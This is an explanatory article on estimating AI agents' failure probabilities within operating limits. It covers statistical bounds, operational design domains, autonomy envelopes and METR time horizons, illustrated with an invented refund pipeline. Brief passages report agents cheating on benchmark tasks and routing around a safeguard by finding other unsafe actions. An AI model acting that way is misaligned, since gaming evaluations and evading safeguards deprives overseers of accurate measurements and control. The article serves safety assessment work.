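# Probabilistic assurance for AI systems: estimating how likely failure is within stated operating limits

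## From asking whether a system can fail to asking how likely it is

Probabilistic assurance means estimating how likely a system is to fail in a defined way under stated conditions, and supporting that estimate with evidence that others can check. Engineers have long done this for aircraft and chemical plants. Researchers now do the same for AI agents, in which a language model (a neural network that produces text) chooses actions such as looking up a record or sending money. An agent may handle the same request differently each time, and its developers can rarely prove that it will never make a serious mistake, but they can try to find out how often it makes one.

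An invented example will recur from here on. A shop handles refunds with three AI agents. One reads the customer's request and collects the order record, another decides whether to pay and how much, and a third checks that decision and releases the money. The failure that worries the shop is a wrong payment. Its manager might make either of these claims about the pipeline:

- It cannot pay wrongly.
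- It pays wrongly in at most 1 of 1,000 runs, for refunds under $200, with 95% confidence.

The absolute claim is more comforting but much harder to support, because one wrong payment refutes it and even a million correct ones don't prove it. The bounded claim sounds weaker, but the shop can test it, set money aside based on it, and find out when it is no longer true.

### The parts of a failure claim

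The bounded claim has six parts, and the manager has left one of them unspoken.

| Part | Meaning | In the invented refund claim |
|---|---|---|
| Failure event | The precisely defined outcome whose probability is at issue | A wrong payment |
| Unit of exposure | What one counts the failures against | One run: a single request, from arrival to payment or refusal |
| Operating limits | The conditions under which the claim holds | Refunds under $200 |
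| Bound | The upper limit on the failure probability | 1 in 1,000 |
| Confidence level | How often the method behind the bound would give a correct bound if testers repeated the whole sampling | 95% |
| Assumptions | What must be true for the evidence to support the bound | Unspoken |

"Wrong payment" needs a precise definition that settles, for example, whether it includes paying $40 when the shop owed $45, or paying the right amount twice. Suppose the shop counts a payment as wrong whenever the amount or the recipient differs from what its refund policy prescribes. An unjustified refusal is then a separate failure event and needs its own bound, since a pipeline that refused every refund would never make a wrong payment.

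The unit matters because a failure rate that is small per run can be large per week. At 1,000 requests a day, a pipeline that only just met the bound would make about one wrong payment a day. The operating limit is also ambiguous. "Refunds under $200" could refer to the amount the customer requests or the amount the pipeline pays, and an agent that misplaces a decimal point can pay $2,000 on a $20 request.

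The manager is making at least three assumptions: that the test requests resembled real ones, that whoever judged the test payments right or wrong did so correctly, and that the shop still runs the model it tested. Any of these could be false without changing the wording of the claim.

The two numbers in the claim describe different kinds of uncertainty. The 1 in 1,000 refers to how often the pipeline errs, while the 95% reflects the testers' uncertainty about that rate, since they have seen a limited number of runs and might have been lucky. Statisticians call randomness in the system itself aleatoric uncertainty and ignorance about the system epistemic uncertainty. More test runs reduce the epistemic uncertainty but don't make the pipeline less error-prone.

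Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write this kind of claim as P(err ≤ ε) > 1 − δ. In the refund case, ε is 0.001 and δ is 0.05, so the outer probability is 95%. The pipeline's true failure rate is fixed but unknown, and the 95% describes the testing procedure, which would give a correct bound in at least 95 of 100 repetitions on average.

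The error inside the brackets is a weighted sum. Bensalem and colleagues go through every possible input, score it 1 if the network gets it wrong and 0 otherwise, and multiply the score by the input's probability of turning up in use. Engineers call those probabilities the operational profile. An agent needs a small change to this formula, because the same request may succeed today and fail tomorrow, so the score becomes a chance of failure:

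p = Σ O(x) · q(x)

Here O(x) is the probability that request x arrives and q(x) is the probability that a run on x ends in a wrong payment. The formula also shows why making the model repeatable would not be enough. If the shop fixed the model's random choices, every q(x) would become 0 or 1, but customers would still send unpredictable requests and the shop still would not know which ones fail.

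Some error may remain however well a system is engineered. Bensalem and colleagues attribute it to cases where people disagree about the right answer, as when two people label the same image differently. If two experienced clerks disagree about how the refund policy applies to a damaged parcel, the shop cannot measure wrong payments more precisely than its clerks agree on which payments are wrong.

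### Why agents resist a yes-or-no guarantee

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text and samples one of them. When the model also directs the work, that sample determines the next step. *LLM-as-Code*, a 2026 paper on the software that surrounds agents, treats this as a structural weakness because no instruction, however well phrased, can guarantee which step the model will choose. If the refund pipeline relies on a model to call the checking agent, the model may fail to call it on some runs.

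Some of the outputs the model could produce are harmful and have a small probability above zero, so one cannot prove that it will never produce a harmful output. Randomness alone does not rule out such a proof, because if every possible output were harmless, one could in principle prove that.

A proof also needs a formal statement of what counts as correct, and tasks given in ordinary language do not come with one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of agents' plans, and concludes that specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, between 24.8% and 34.2% of language models' translations from natural language into a formal planning notation had the right meaning. Many more were well formed, which is dangerous because a verifier can check a plan against a well-formed formula that has the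 wrong meaning. The review covers work published by May 2026, so newer models may well do better, and it gives its lowest certainty rating to seven of its nine main findings. Even a perfect translator could not recover a rule that was never there, as when the shop's policy does not cover a parcel chewed by the neighbour's dog.

Uncertainty in the environment is another obstacle. In 2023, Bensalem and colleagues judged that it made a deterministic guarantee infeasible in practice for learned components in cars and medical devices. The refund pipeline has the same problem. The carrier's website may list a parcel as lost when the customer has already received it, and the agents may then pay a refund that isn't owed, even if their reasoning is faultless. A proof can assume that the carrier's records are accurate, but the guarantee then holds only when they are.

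Size is the remaining obstacle. In the same 2023 survey of methods, techniques that compute approximate bounds on a network's behaviour could handle up to about 10,000 hidden neurons, while networks in real use had at least millions. The survey also argued that verification was unlikely to work on networks, since it already struggled with ordinary programs of several thousand lines. Events in 2026, discussed below, have weakened that argument. The survey's point about meaning has held up better. A variable in a program usually has a meaning ("amount owed"), but a neuron usually has no clear one, so nobody knows which statement about neurons would amount to "decides refunds correctly". Much of the verification work on networks has concerned robustness, that is, whether a small change to the input can flip the output, and even complete success at that would not show that a system decides refunds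 correctly.

Of these obstacles, the missing specification seems the hardest to overcome. Developers can switch off random sampling, write down assumptions about the environment, and buy more computing power, but they cannot prove that a system meets a specification nobody has managed to write.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *Position*, a paper on safety layers for language-model agents. They prefer yes-or-no certification where it is achievable, but hold that it is ill-defined for a whole system built on a language model, because the model is not deterministic. That claim is too broad. "No run ever pays out more than $200" is a definite claim about a random system, and the right code around the model can make it true. Their argument does work for properties that depend on the model's judgement, such as "no run pays the wrong customer".

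### Numerical targets in older industries

Safety engineers have long estimated how likely failures are. Under regulators' guidance for large passenger aircraft, any catastrophic failure condition should have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour. No manufacturer can test for that directly, since a billion hours is more than 100,000 years. Engineers instead estimate the probability by combining measured failure rates of components with arguments about redundancy, such as that two independent pumps rarely fail in the same hour.

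IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels. For a function that rarely has to act, such as closing an emergency shutdown valve, level 1 means a probability of failure between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 each time it is needed. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so level 4 means a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. For functions that work continuously, the standard instead limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

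On the scale for rarely used functions, the hypothetical refund pipeline would fall on the border between levels 2 and 3. This rating makes it look safer than it is, because the pipeline acts a thousand times a day, while the valve may have to act only once in several years.

A more serious limit to the precedent is that in both industries the numbers apply chiefly to hardware, which wears out and breaks at measurable rates. For software, the aviation and industrial standards mostly prescribe how carefully a team must specify, write and test it, with stricter demands where a failure would do more harm. Those methods depend on a specification. Bensalem and colleagues argued in 2023 that specifications and requirements make very high reliability possible for conventional systems, and that learned models, which lack them, are unlikely to achieve it. They added that assessors of conventional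 safety-critical software can at least consider the possibility that a program has no faults, whereas failures in a learned model are too easy to find for that. Anyone who estimates a failure rate for an agent can therefore express it in the same form as the older targets, but needs a different source of evidence.

### The origin of "Dynamic Probabilistic Assurance"

In September 2025, *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposed a new approach to AI agents called "Dynamic Probabilistic Assurance". Koohestani shifts the critical question from whether the system will fail to how probable failure or success is "within a given time interval / budget".

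The question should include a budget because agents can fail by continuing to work without making progress. Koohestani's example is RepairAgent, an agent that fixes software bugs by forming a hypothesis, searching the code and trying a patch. It can keep repeating these steps and spend a great deal of money on a repair that was never likely to work. "Will it find a fix?" has no useful answer until someone says how long it may try. For the refund pipeline, the question might be, "What is the probability that this request ends in a wrong payment within 50 calls to the model?"

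"Dynamic" refers to when the analysis is done. Koohestani argues that analysis before release describes the agent at one moment, under fixed assumptions, and that a proof that holds then may no longer hold once the agent is operating in the real world. His prototype, AgentGuard, therefore keeps re-estimating the probabilities from a record of what the agent does as it runs.

The idea was older than the name, as Bensalem and colleagues had suggested two years earlier using recorded runtime data to judge whether a system would run without failure "in the next hour, with high probability". Koohestani applied it to language-model agents and built working software. The evidence for this approach is thin, because the paper offers a prototype and a worked example but does not compare the estimated probabilities with how often the agent actually failed. Developers also have to define the agent's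 possible states by hand.

He was also more hopeful about specification than later reviewers, and judged language models quite good at turning written requirements into formal ones. The figures from Dantas and colleagues are a reason for caution, although they concern planning problems, while his examples were tools for engineering requirements.

### Proof is getting cheaper

A sceptic could reasonably object that probabilistic assurance gives up on proof just as proof is becoming practical. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (December 2025) forecast that AI would bring formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, into the mainstream. He argued that it does not matter if a language model writes nonsense, because a small, trustworthy program called a proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again.

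A large example followed less than a year later. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published in October with the firm Theorem, describes how the company's Claude model proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such work had historically taken experts years, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that this project took a few weeks.

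The project started with a set of fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watch for a crash. Because fuzzing samples the possible inputs, a long run without a crash suggests that crashes are rare. The project restated what each test expects as a property of every input under 64 megabytes, which is that the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs, and the checker of a proof system called Rocq verified them. For those 239 entry points, the engineers moved in the opposite direction from Koohestani, from having seen no failures to having proof that none can occur on inputs under that limit.

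Other results from the same autumn support this. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof that covers a Linux process from start to finish as it runs a program compiled for the processors in most PCs and servers. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny of Anthropic had a model formalise the code of the company's toolkit for building agents, and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. This case is particularly relevant because the toolkit is the ordinary software that surrounds an agent's model.

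A proof that a system cannot fail also has operating limits. The no-crash proofs assume a single-threaded program on a modelled RISC-V processor, with modelled Linux behaviour and a fixed amount of memory, and as EconoTimes notes, they do not rule out other bugs in the libraries. According to *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a proof in general depends on a property, a model, assumptions, abstractions, and a match between the formal object and the system people actually run. Keles (2026), who is otherwise very optimistic about the field in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

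Tolmach and Klaus identify specification and modelling as the new bottleneck, as Dantas and colleagues did for agents. The fuzz-test project avoided this problem by checking for crashes, which take almost no interpretation to recognise. There is no similar agreement on, for example, whether a customer deserved a refund.

The sensible response is to divide the system: prove what is deterministic and bound what is not. In the invented pipeline, ordinary code moves the money, and the shop could have that code proved to obey four rules:

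- It never pays $200 or more.
- It never pays twice for the same order.
- It sends money only to the card that paid for the order.
- It never pays without a recorded approval from the checking agent.

If the proof's assumptions hold, the agents can no longer pay $2,000 in answer to a $20 request. They can still make a payment that passes every mechanical check but goes to a customer whose claim they should have refused or reduced. Avoiding that error takes judgement, so the bound on its probability has to come from measurement. The proof and the measurement can then be combined to limit the expected loss. With a proved cap of $200 and a measured bound of 1 in 1,000, the expected loss from wrong payments is below 20 cents a run. The 95% confidence applies only to the measured bound.

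How much a team can prove about its pipeline depends on how the team builds it. If a model decides when to call the checking agent, the call happens only with some probability. Ordinary code can guarantee the call on every request, though not the quality of the check. *LLM-as-Code* recommends writing a loop in code when it must run a set number of times.

However, rules on single actions will not be enough on their own. Dantas and colleagues studied agents that carry out transactions and found that a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. When the safeguard blocked one path, the agents found other unsafe ones. This is one study and needs repeating. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, is about right in saying that formal verification cannot remove every risk but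 can secure a large share of the vulnerable components.

### Deterministic, probabilistic and statistical guarantees

In 2023, Bensalem and colleagues ranked three kinds of guarantee from strongest to weakest. A deterministic guarantee rules out the failure altogether. A probabilistic guarantee puts a limit on the failure's probability, and that limit is certain to hold. A statistical guarantee infers the limit from a sample, so it comes with a confidence level.

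For the refund pipeline, "the code never pays $200 or more" is a deterministic guarantee, and "at most 1 wrong payment in 1,000 runs, with 95% confidence" is a statistical one. A probabilistic guarantee would drop "with 95% confidence", but to give one, the shop would need to know the relevant probabilities instead of estimating them. Those probabilities can be known for a fair die or a well-understood random algorithm, but the 2023 paper found no practical way to get tight guarantees of this kind for learned systems.

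Writers do not use these terms consistently. In their 2026 paper, Bensalem and colleagues explicitly define "guarantee" as any bound on the probability that a requirement holds. Koohestani calls his guarantees probabilistic, but his software estimates the probabilities from observed frequencies and the paper gives no confidence level for them, so under the 2023 ranking the guarantees are statistical at best. If the probabilities behind an agent's "probabilistic guarantee" come from test runs or logs, the guarantee also needs a confidence level, which may be missing or stated elsewhere.

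The weaker forms have one more gap. *HCC+* (2026), a paper on certifying part of a language model's attention mechanism, notes that probabilistic guarantees are often tighter for typical cases but do not rule out adversarial inputs. A deterministic guarantee covers every input within its assumptions, including any that an attacker chooses. The bound of 1 in 1,000 holds when requests arrive as they do from the shop's ordinary customers. A fraudster who finds a wording that makes the agents pay will use it every time, and for those requests the failure rate may be close to 1.

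## How operating limits define and change the failure probability

The failure rate of the invented refund pipeline depends on the conditions it runs under. The pipeline fails at one rate on short emails about a single order, at another on photographed receipts, and at a third when the carrier's tracking site is out of date. The shop can quote a single figure only after saying which of these conditions will occur and how often.

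Operating limits can restrict almost anything that affects the chance of a wrong payment:

| Kind of limit | Invented example | What can hold the pipeline to it |
|---|---|---|
| Input types | Emails in English about one order | Something that recognises other emails |
| Environment | The carrier's records are available and accurate | Code can notice an outage, but not a false record |
| Tools and permissions | Read orders; refund the original card | Code |
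| Money or data at stake | Under $200; one customer's record | Code |
| Number of steps | At most 50 calls to the model | Code |
| Time | At most ten minutes per request | Code |
| Human checkpoints | A clerk approves every repeat claim | Code can force the pause, but not the clerk's attention |

The agents cannot go beyond a limit that correct code enforces, such as the $200 cap described earlier. But such code cannot establish that an email resembles the ones the shop tested, or that a parcel listed as lost really is lost. For those limits, the shop needs a way to detect when the pipeline is outside them, and it will sometimes fail to do so.

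### The operational design domain

Engineers document a self-driving vehicle's operating limits as an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which the vehicle is approved to drive itself. ISO 34503, an international standard published in 2023, provides a common vocabulary for describing ODDs. Its main categories are scenery (such as the type of road), environmental conditions (such as rain and light) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). If a car's ODD is dry motorways in daylight, its safety claim covers only those conditions. A crash on a snowy lane would not count against the claim, although the car should have noticed the snow and stopped.

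In their 2026 paper on safety layers, Bensalem and colleagues adapt the idea of operating limits to agents built on language models. They keep three established dimensions: the physical setting, what the sensors can perceive, and context such as the time of day. They add governance (who may authorise what) and social norms such as privacy. These additions matter most for office agents, which aren't affected by road conditions but can easily act on instructions from someone who had no right to give them.

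The ODD determines whether the agent may act at all, and what the paper calls the autonomy envelope determines how freely it may act. The envelope has three parts: a level of autonomy, a set of permitted actions and tools, and a maximum horizon (how far the agent may go before a checkpoint). It can shrink while the system runs. In the paper's example, a care robot has to visit three rooms. It may use a dimly lit corridor if it stays below a set speed, but it may not enter a room where a clinical procedure is under way.

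Suppose the carrier's website goes down while the refund pipeline is running. The shop could lower the level of autonomy from "pays" to "proposes a payment to a clerk", withdraw the payment tool, and require a checkpoint after 10 model calls instead of 50. Most requests could still go forward, which makes this more useful than an on-off switch.

Bensalem and colleagues want the verdict on whether the agent is inside its ODD to be a definite yes or no, which makes it easy to audit. But the verdict depends on an estimate of the state of the world, and even a strict rule can give the wrong answer if that estimate is wrong. They accept that the verdict needs its own probabilistic guarantee across many cases.

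### The same system with a different mix of requests

Inside the limits, conditions still differ in difficulty. If the shop sorts requests into conditions that don't overlap and together cover everything it permits, then

P(fail) = Σ P(condition) × P(fail | condition)

This is the operational profile formula given earlier, with requests grouped into types. Suppose the invented pipeline pays wrongly on 0.05% of routine emails and on 1% of emails with attachments. If 10% of emails have attachments, the overall failure probability is 0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.145%. Then the shop starts asking customers to photograph damaged goods, and the share with attachments rises to 40%. The failure probability becomes 0.6 × 0.05% + 0.4 × 1% = 0.43%, about three times as high, although nobody has changed the model, the prompts or the code.

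The manager's claim of at most 1 wrong payment in 1,000 runs was already false when 10% of emails had attachments. At these rates, it holds only while less than about 5.3% of emails have attachments, a condition the claim omits.

The formula also shows where improvement would help most. At a 10% share, attachments cause more than two thirds of the wrong payments. Halving the error rate on routine emails would bring the total down only to 0.1225%, while halving it on attachments would bring it to 0.095%. Narrowing the limits so that a clerk handles every email with an attachment would lower the pipeline's rate to 0.05% without any improvement in the agents.

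Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, points out that a safety claim tied to an ODD can be read as applying to every condition inside the ODD or only to the average across them. The refund pipeline's failure probability is 1% under the first reading and 0.145% under the second. The average takes less testing to support, because testers can neglect conditions that rarely occur, but it holds only while the mix of conditions stays the same. The stricter claim holds however that mix changes, so it is safer where an attacker can choose the condition. However, the 1% for "emails with attachments" is itself an average over clear photographs and illegible scans, so a change in the mix of attachments can raise it too.

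### Updating the mix and the failure rates separately

The shop doesn't know the mix or the failure rates exactly. Popov, of City St George's, University of London, models both uncertainties together for self-driving cars. For each driving condition, he treats the probability of an accident per mile as a random variable and describes the assessor's belief about it with a Beta distribution. A Beta(α, β) distribution has an average of α/(α + β), roughly as if the assessor had already seen α accidents in α + β miles. After N more miles with r accidents, it becomes Beta(α + r, β + N − r).

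The mix gets a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the same idea to more than two outcomes. Each condition has a weight that increases by one for every mile driven in that condition, whether or not an accident occurs.

In Popov's worked example there are five conditions. The worst starts at Beta(2, 299), an average of about 0.66% per mile, and the starting weights of 10, 10, 40, 30 and 10 put 10% of miles in it. Five cars then drive 100 miles each. He plots the resulting beliefs as curves, and his starting values and mileages give these averages:

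| Estimate | Share of miles in the worst condition | Expected accidents per mile |
|---|---|---|
| Any car before the drive | 10% | 0.23% |
| Car 1, no accidents, own data | 8.5% | 0.21% |
| Car 3, no accidents, own data | 27.5% | 0.30% |
| Car 3, no accidents, own mix with the fleet's accident data | 27.5% | 0.26% |
| Car 3, two accidents, own data | 27.5% | 0.40% |

Car 3 drove 100 miles without an accident, and its estimated accident rate fell in all five conditions. But its overall estimate rose from 0.23% to 0.30% because 45 of those miles were in the worst condition, an increase that counting accidents alone would not have shown.

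The fourth row is Popov's main proposal. Each car estimates its own mix, since no other car drives the same roads, but uses accident rates from the whole fleet, which has driven five times as far. The manufacturer could then warn or recall only the cars whose mix makes them too dangerous. Shops running the same refund software could also pool their data on wrong payments by type of email, and each could weight the pooled rates by the mix of emails it receives. Pooling would not help with a type of email that none of the shops had received.

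The example is contrived. Its rate of one accident every few hundred miles is unrealistically high, and Popov found no accident database in the United States, Britain or Germany with enough detail to test the method. The size of the jump also depends heavily on the starting weights, which add up to only 100 miles. If the assessor had started with the same mix but with weights adding up to 10,000 miles, Car 3's drive would have raised the share in the worst condition only from 10% to about 10.3%. Whoever sets up the method therefore has to choose between small starting weights, which let the estimate change quickly when the mix changes, and large ones, which keep a few unusual days from changing it much.

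It also assumes that beliefs about different conditions are independent and that every mile goes into the right category. But a single fault can cause accidents in several conditions, and Popov shows that positive correlation between these beliefs makes high overall accident rates more probable. Sorting may be harder for agents than for cars, because a car can measure rain, while deciding whether an email is routine may itself take a language model.

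### When the system leaves its limits

Outside the limits the shop has no test results, so the cautious course is to count every run there as a failure. That gives an upper bound:

P(fail) ≤ P(fail | inside) × P(inside) + P(outside)

Suppose the invented pipeline fails on 0.1% of runs inside its limits, and 2% of requests fall outside them, perhaps because the customer has bundled three orders into one complaint. If every request outside the limits is counted as a failure, the overall failure probability is at most 0.098% + 2%, or about 2.1%. Agents that never failed inside the limits would lower this bound only to 2%.

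Now suppose the shop leaves the agents unchanged and adds a detector that catches 95% of the outside requests and passes them to a clerk. Only 0.1% of all requests are now both outside the limits and undetected. If the clerk handles the caught requests correctly, the bound falls to about 0.2%, a tenth of what it was. Improving detection helps more than improving the agents as long as undetected outside requests are more common than failures inside the limits. Here the two are about equal, so improving the agents becomes worthwhile again.

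At 1,000 requests a day, the detector would catch 19 of the 20 outside requests. But if it also wrongly flagged 5% of the ordinary ones, the clerk would receive another 49 a day and might start approving requests without reading them. Popov notes that both the detection and the move to a safe state can fail, but leaves the consequences out of his model.

The share of unnoticed exits is also hard to measure, because they look like ordinary runs in the logs. The shop would need someone to check a random sample of the requests that the detector let through.

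Counting every run outside the limits as a failure is usually too pessimistic, since the agents will get some of those requests right by luck or general competence. The shop could replace the assumed 100% failure rate with a measured one, but it would have to test those conditions first, and it could then include them in the limits.

### Task length and reliability

A limit on the length of a task restricts how many chances the agent has to go wrong. The simplest model assumes a constant hazard, which means that an agent still on track is equally likely to fail in each further minute. The probability of getting through a task of length t is then

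P(success) = exp(−λt)

where λ is the hazard. Doubling the length squares the probability of success, so an agent that completes 90% of one-hour tasks would complete 81% of two-hour tasks.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this model to measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do. METR's main figure is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which it predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, and the agent is often several times faster. If the hazard is constant, the 50% time horizon is a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom. Ord suggested as an explanation that a long task consists of many subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task.

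Under this model, higher reliability requires much shorter tasks. The longest task an agent can do with success probability p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times its 50% horizon. This is about a third of the horizon for 80% success, a seventh for 90% and a seventieth for 99%, and each further nine divides the length by about ten. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours could do tasks of nearly 4 hours with 80% success, but only about 10 minutes with 99% and 1 minute with 99.9%.

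The measured horizons can test the first of these predictions. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both horizons for six models from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026, and the last column here adds what a constant hazard would predict:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon under a constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 min | 95 min |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 min | 110 min |
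| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 min | 114 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 min | 124 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 min | 232 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 186 min | 336 min |

The model's predictions are too optimistic for all six, by factors of 1.4 to 3.3. Four predictions still lie within the 95% intervals around METR's estimates, and the six are not independent tests because they all involved the same tasks. But since all the errors are in the same direction, assuming a constant hazard looks like a poor way to predict how much shorter a task must be to achieve higher reliability.

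These models date from April 2026 or earlier. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on November 20, and also warned that capabilities were getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and the ratios in the table still hold, the 80% horizon would be between 4 and 9 hours.

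A time horizon, like any failure rate, depends on the conditions under which it is measured. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it stressed the importance of defining which distribution of tasks a horizon describes. A horizon also depends on what counts as failure. In June, METR (2026) estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, but considered neither figure robust.

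The gap between benchmarks and ordinary work may be even larger. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work, and estimates that the extrapolations are 33 and 41 times too long. Those multiples are rough, but a large gap is plausible because METR chooses self-contained tasks with clear success criteria, and real work is messier.

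### Whether the hazard falls during a task

Hamilton (2026) replaced the constant hazard with a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up his earlier hypothesis because of these results.

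A lower κ shortens the tasks an agent can complete with high reliability, because it puts more of the risk at the start, where it affects even short tasks. With κ at 0.6, the agent with a 12-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 37 seconds, compared with 10 minutes under a constant hazard.

Neither figure is safe to use, because the Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve diverge at the extremes, even though Hamilton found that they fitted about equally well overall. Ord estimates that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's, and calls such horizons "deeply uncertain". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no 99% figure because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort it. A shop that needs 99.9% reliability therefore has to test its own short tasks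 rather than rely on a curve fitted to long ones.

The hazard can appear to fall with time in a combined curve even if it is constant within every task. This happens when some tasks are much more hazardous than others, because agents soon fail the hazardous ones and the successes on long tasks come mostly from the easy ones. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves like METR's cannot rule it out.

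METR reports that, of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For an agent like that, "tasks under three hours" is a weak operating limit, and a limit on the type of task would probably exclude more failures.

Zhao used this agreement between repeated runs to separate differences between tasks from changes within them. The main analyses gave no evidence that the hazard falls during a task, and for several leading models it seemed to rise. But this interpretation assumes that the first steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps done as a separate short task.

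Zhao tested that assumption with chains of simple arithmetic in which each step uses the previous result and the next numbers from two lists. Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains, eight times each, at lengths of 24 and 48 steps. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when another 24 followed. In further experiments, Zhao traced most of this model's loss to the longer lists in the prompt. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, lost more accuracy in a similar test with chains of 48 and 96 steps. So the assumption can fail, and it is still unknown whether the hazard rises or falls within METR's tasks.

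The same experiments are relevant to the maximum horizon in the autonomy envelope. Under a constant hazard, splitting a task in half reduces the risk only if the checkpoint catches mistakes, because the two halves together carry the same risk as the whole. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate result, the error rate returned to that of a short task. These were small open models doing arithmetic, and such a fresh start requires a verified intermediate result. In the refund pipeline, ordinary code could check the order number and the amount paid against the shop's database, and the deciding agent could then start from only those facts instead of the long email thread.

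## Bounding a failure rate from test runs

Suppose the invented shop runs its refund pipeline on 3,000 test requests, checks every payment, and finds none wrong. The true failure rate could be zero, or it could be a small number that the test was lucky enough to miss. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, then n runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean test becomes, and at some point it is so unlikely that the shop can reject that value of p and all higher ones. If the shop draws this line at a probability of α, the failure bound U satisfies

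(1 − U)^n = α, which gives U = 1 − α^(1/n)

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05, and 3,000 clean runs give a bound of 0.0998%, just enough to support the manager's claim of at most 1 wrong payment in 1,000 runs. U is roughly 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. It follows because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small U, the logarithm of 1 − U is about −U. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

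If the shop grows to 10,000 refunds a day, a failure rate of "at most 0.1%" could still mean 10 wrong payments a day. Limiting them to one a day requires a bound of 0.01%, which takes about 30,000 clean runs to establish.

A pipeline also needs a true failure rate far below the bound to have a good chance of passing. A pipeline with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half of what the manager allows, would get through 3,000 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, it would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 58,000.

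### When some runs fail

A single wrong payment doesn't make the test useless. The Clopper–Pearson method, which dates from 1934, gives a bound for any number of failures k. It finds the failure rate at which k or fewer failures in n runs would have a probability of exactly α:

Σ C(n, i) · U^i · (1 − U)^(n−i) = α, summed over i from 0 to k

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n runs fail. With k = 0 only one term remains, and the equation is the one for a clean test. Statistics software solves it directly, and at 95% confidence it gives these results:

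| Wrong payments found | Bound after 3,000 runs | Runs needed for a bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 4,700 |
| 2 | 0.21% | 6,300 |
| 5 | 0.35% | 10,500 |
| 10 | 0.56% | 17,000 |

Longer tests bring the bound closer to the observed rate. Ten failures in 17,000 runs is an observed rate of 0.06%, not far below the bound of 0.1%.

These figures hold only if the shop fixes the number of runs in advance. If it keeps testing until the bound looks good enough, the true confidence is below 95% (continuous monitoring needs other formulas). If it changes a prompt because of a failure, it has a new pipeline and must start counting again. Testing many versions and keeping the one with no failures can also give a misleading result. Suppose the shop tries 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of 0.1%. Each has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure,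 so there is a 64% chance that at least one of them does.

### The limit for very rare failures

Each tenfold reduction in the bound takes ten times as many runs. In 1993, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered targets like the one for aircraft, which is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that software meets this target takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years on a thousand computers running day and night. Butler and Finelli also rejected running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates, because showing that the programs fail independently would take an equally long test.

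Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by calculating the chance that a clean record will continue. If an assessor starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible and then sees n clean runs, the probability that the next m are also clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 3,000 clean runs, the shop has only a 50% chance that the next 3,000 will all be clean. For a 99% chance, it would need about 297,000 clean runs first.

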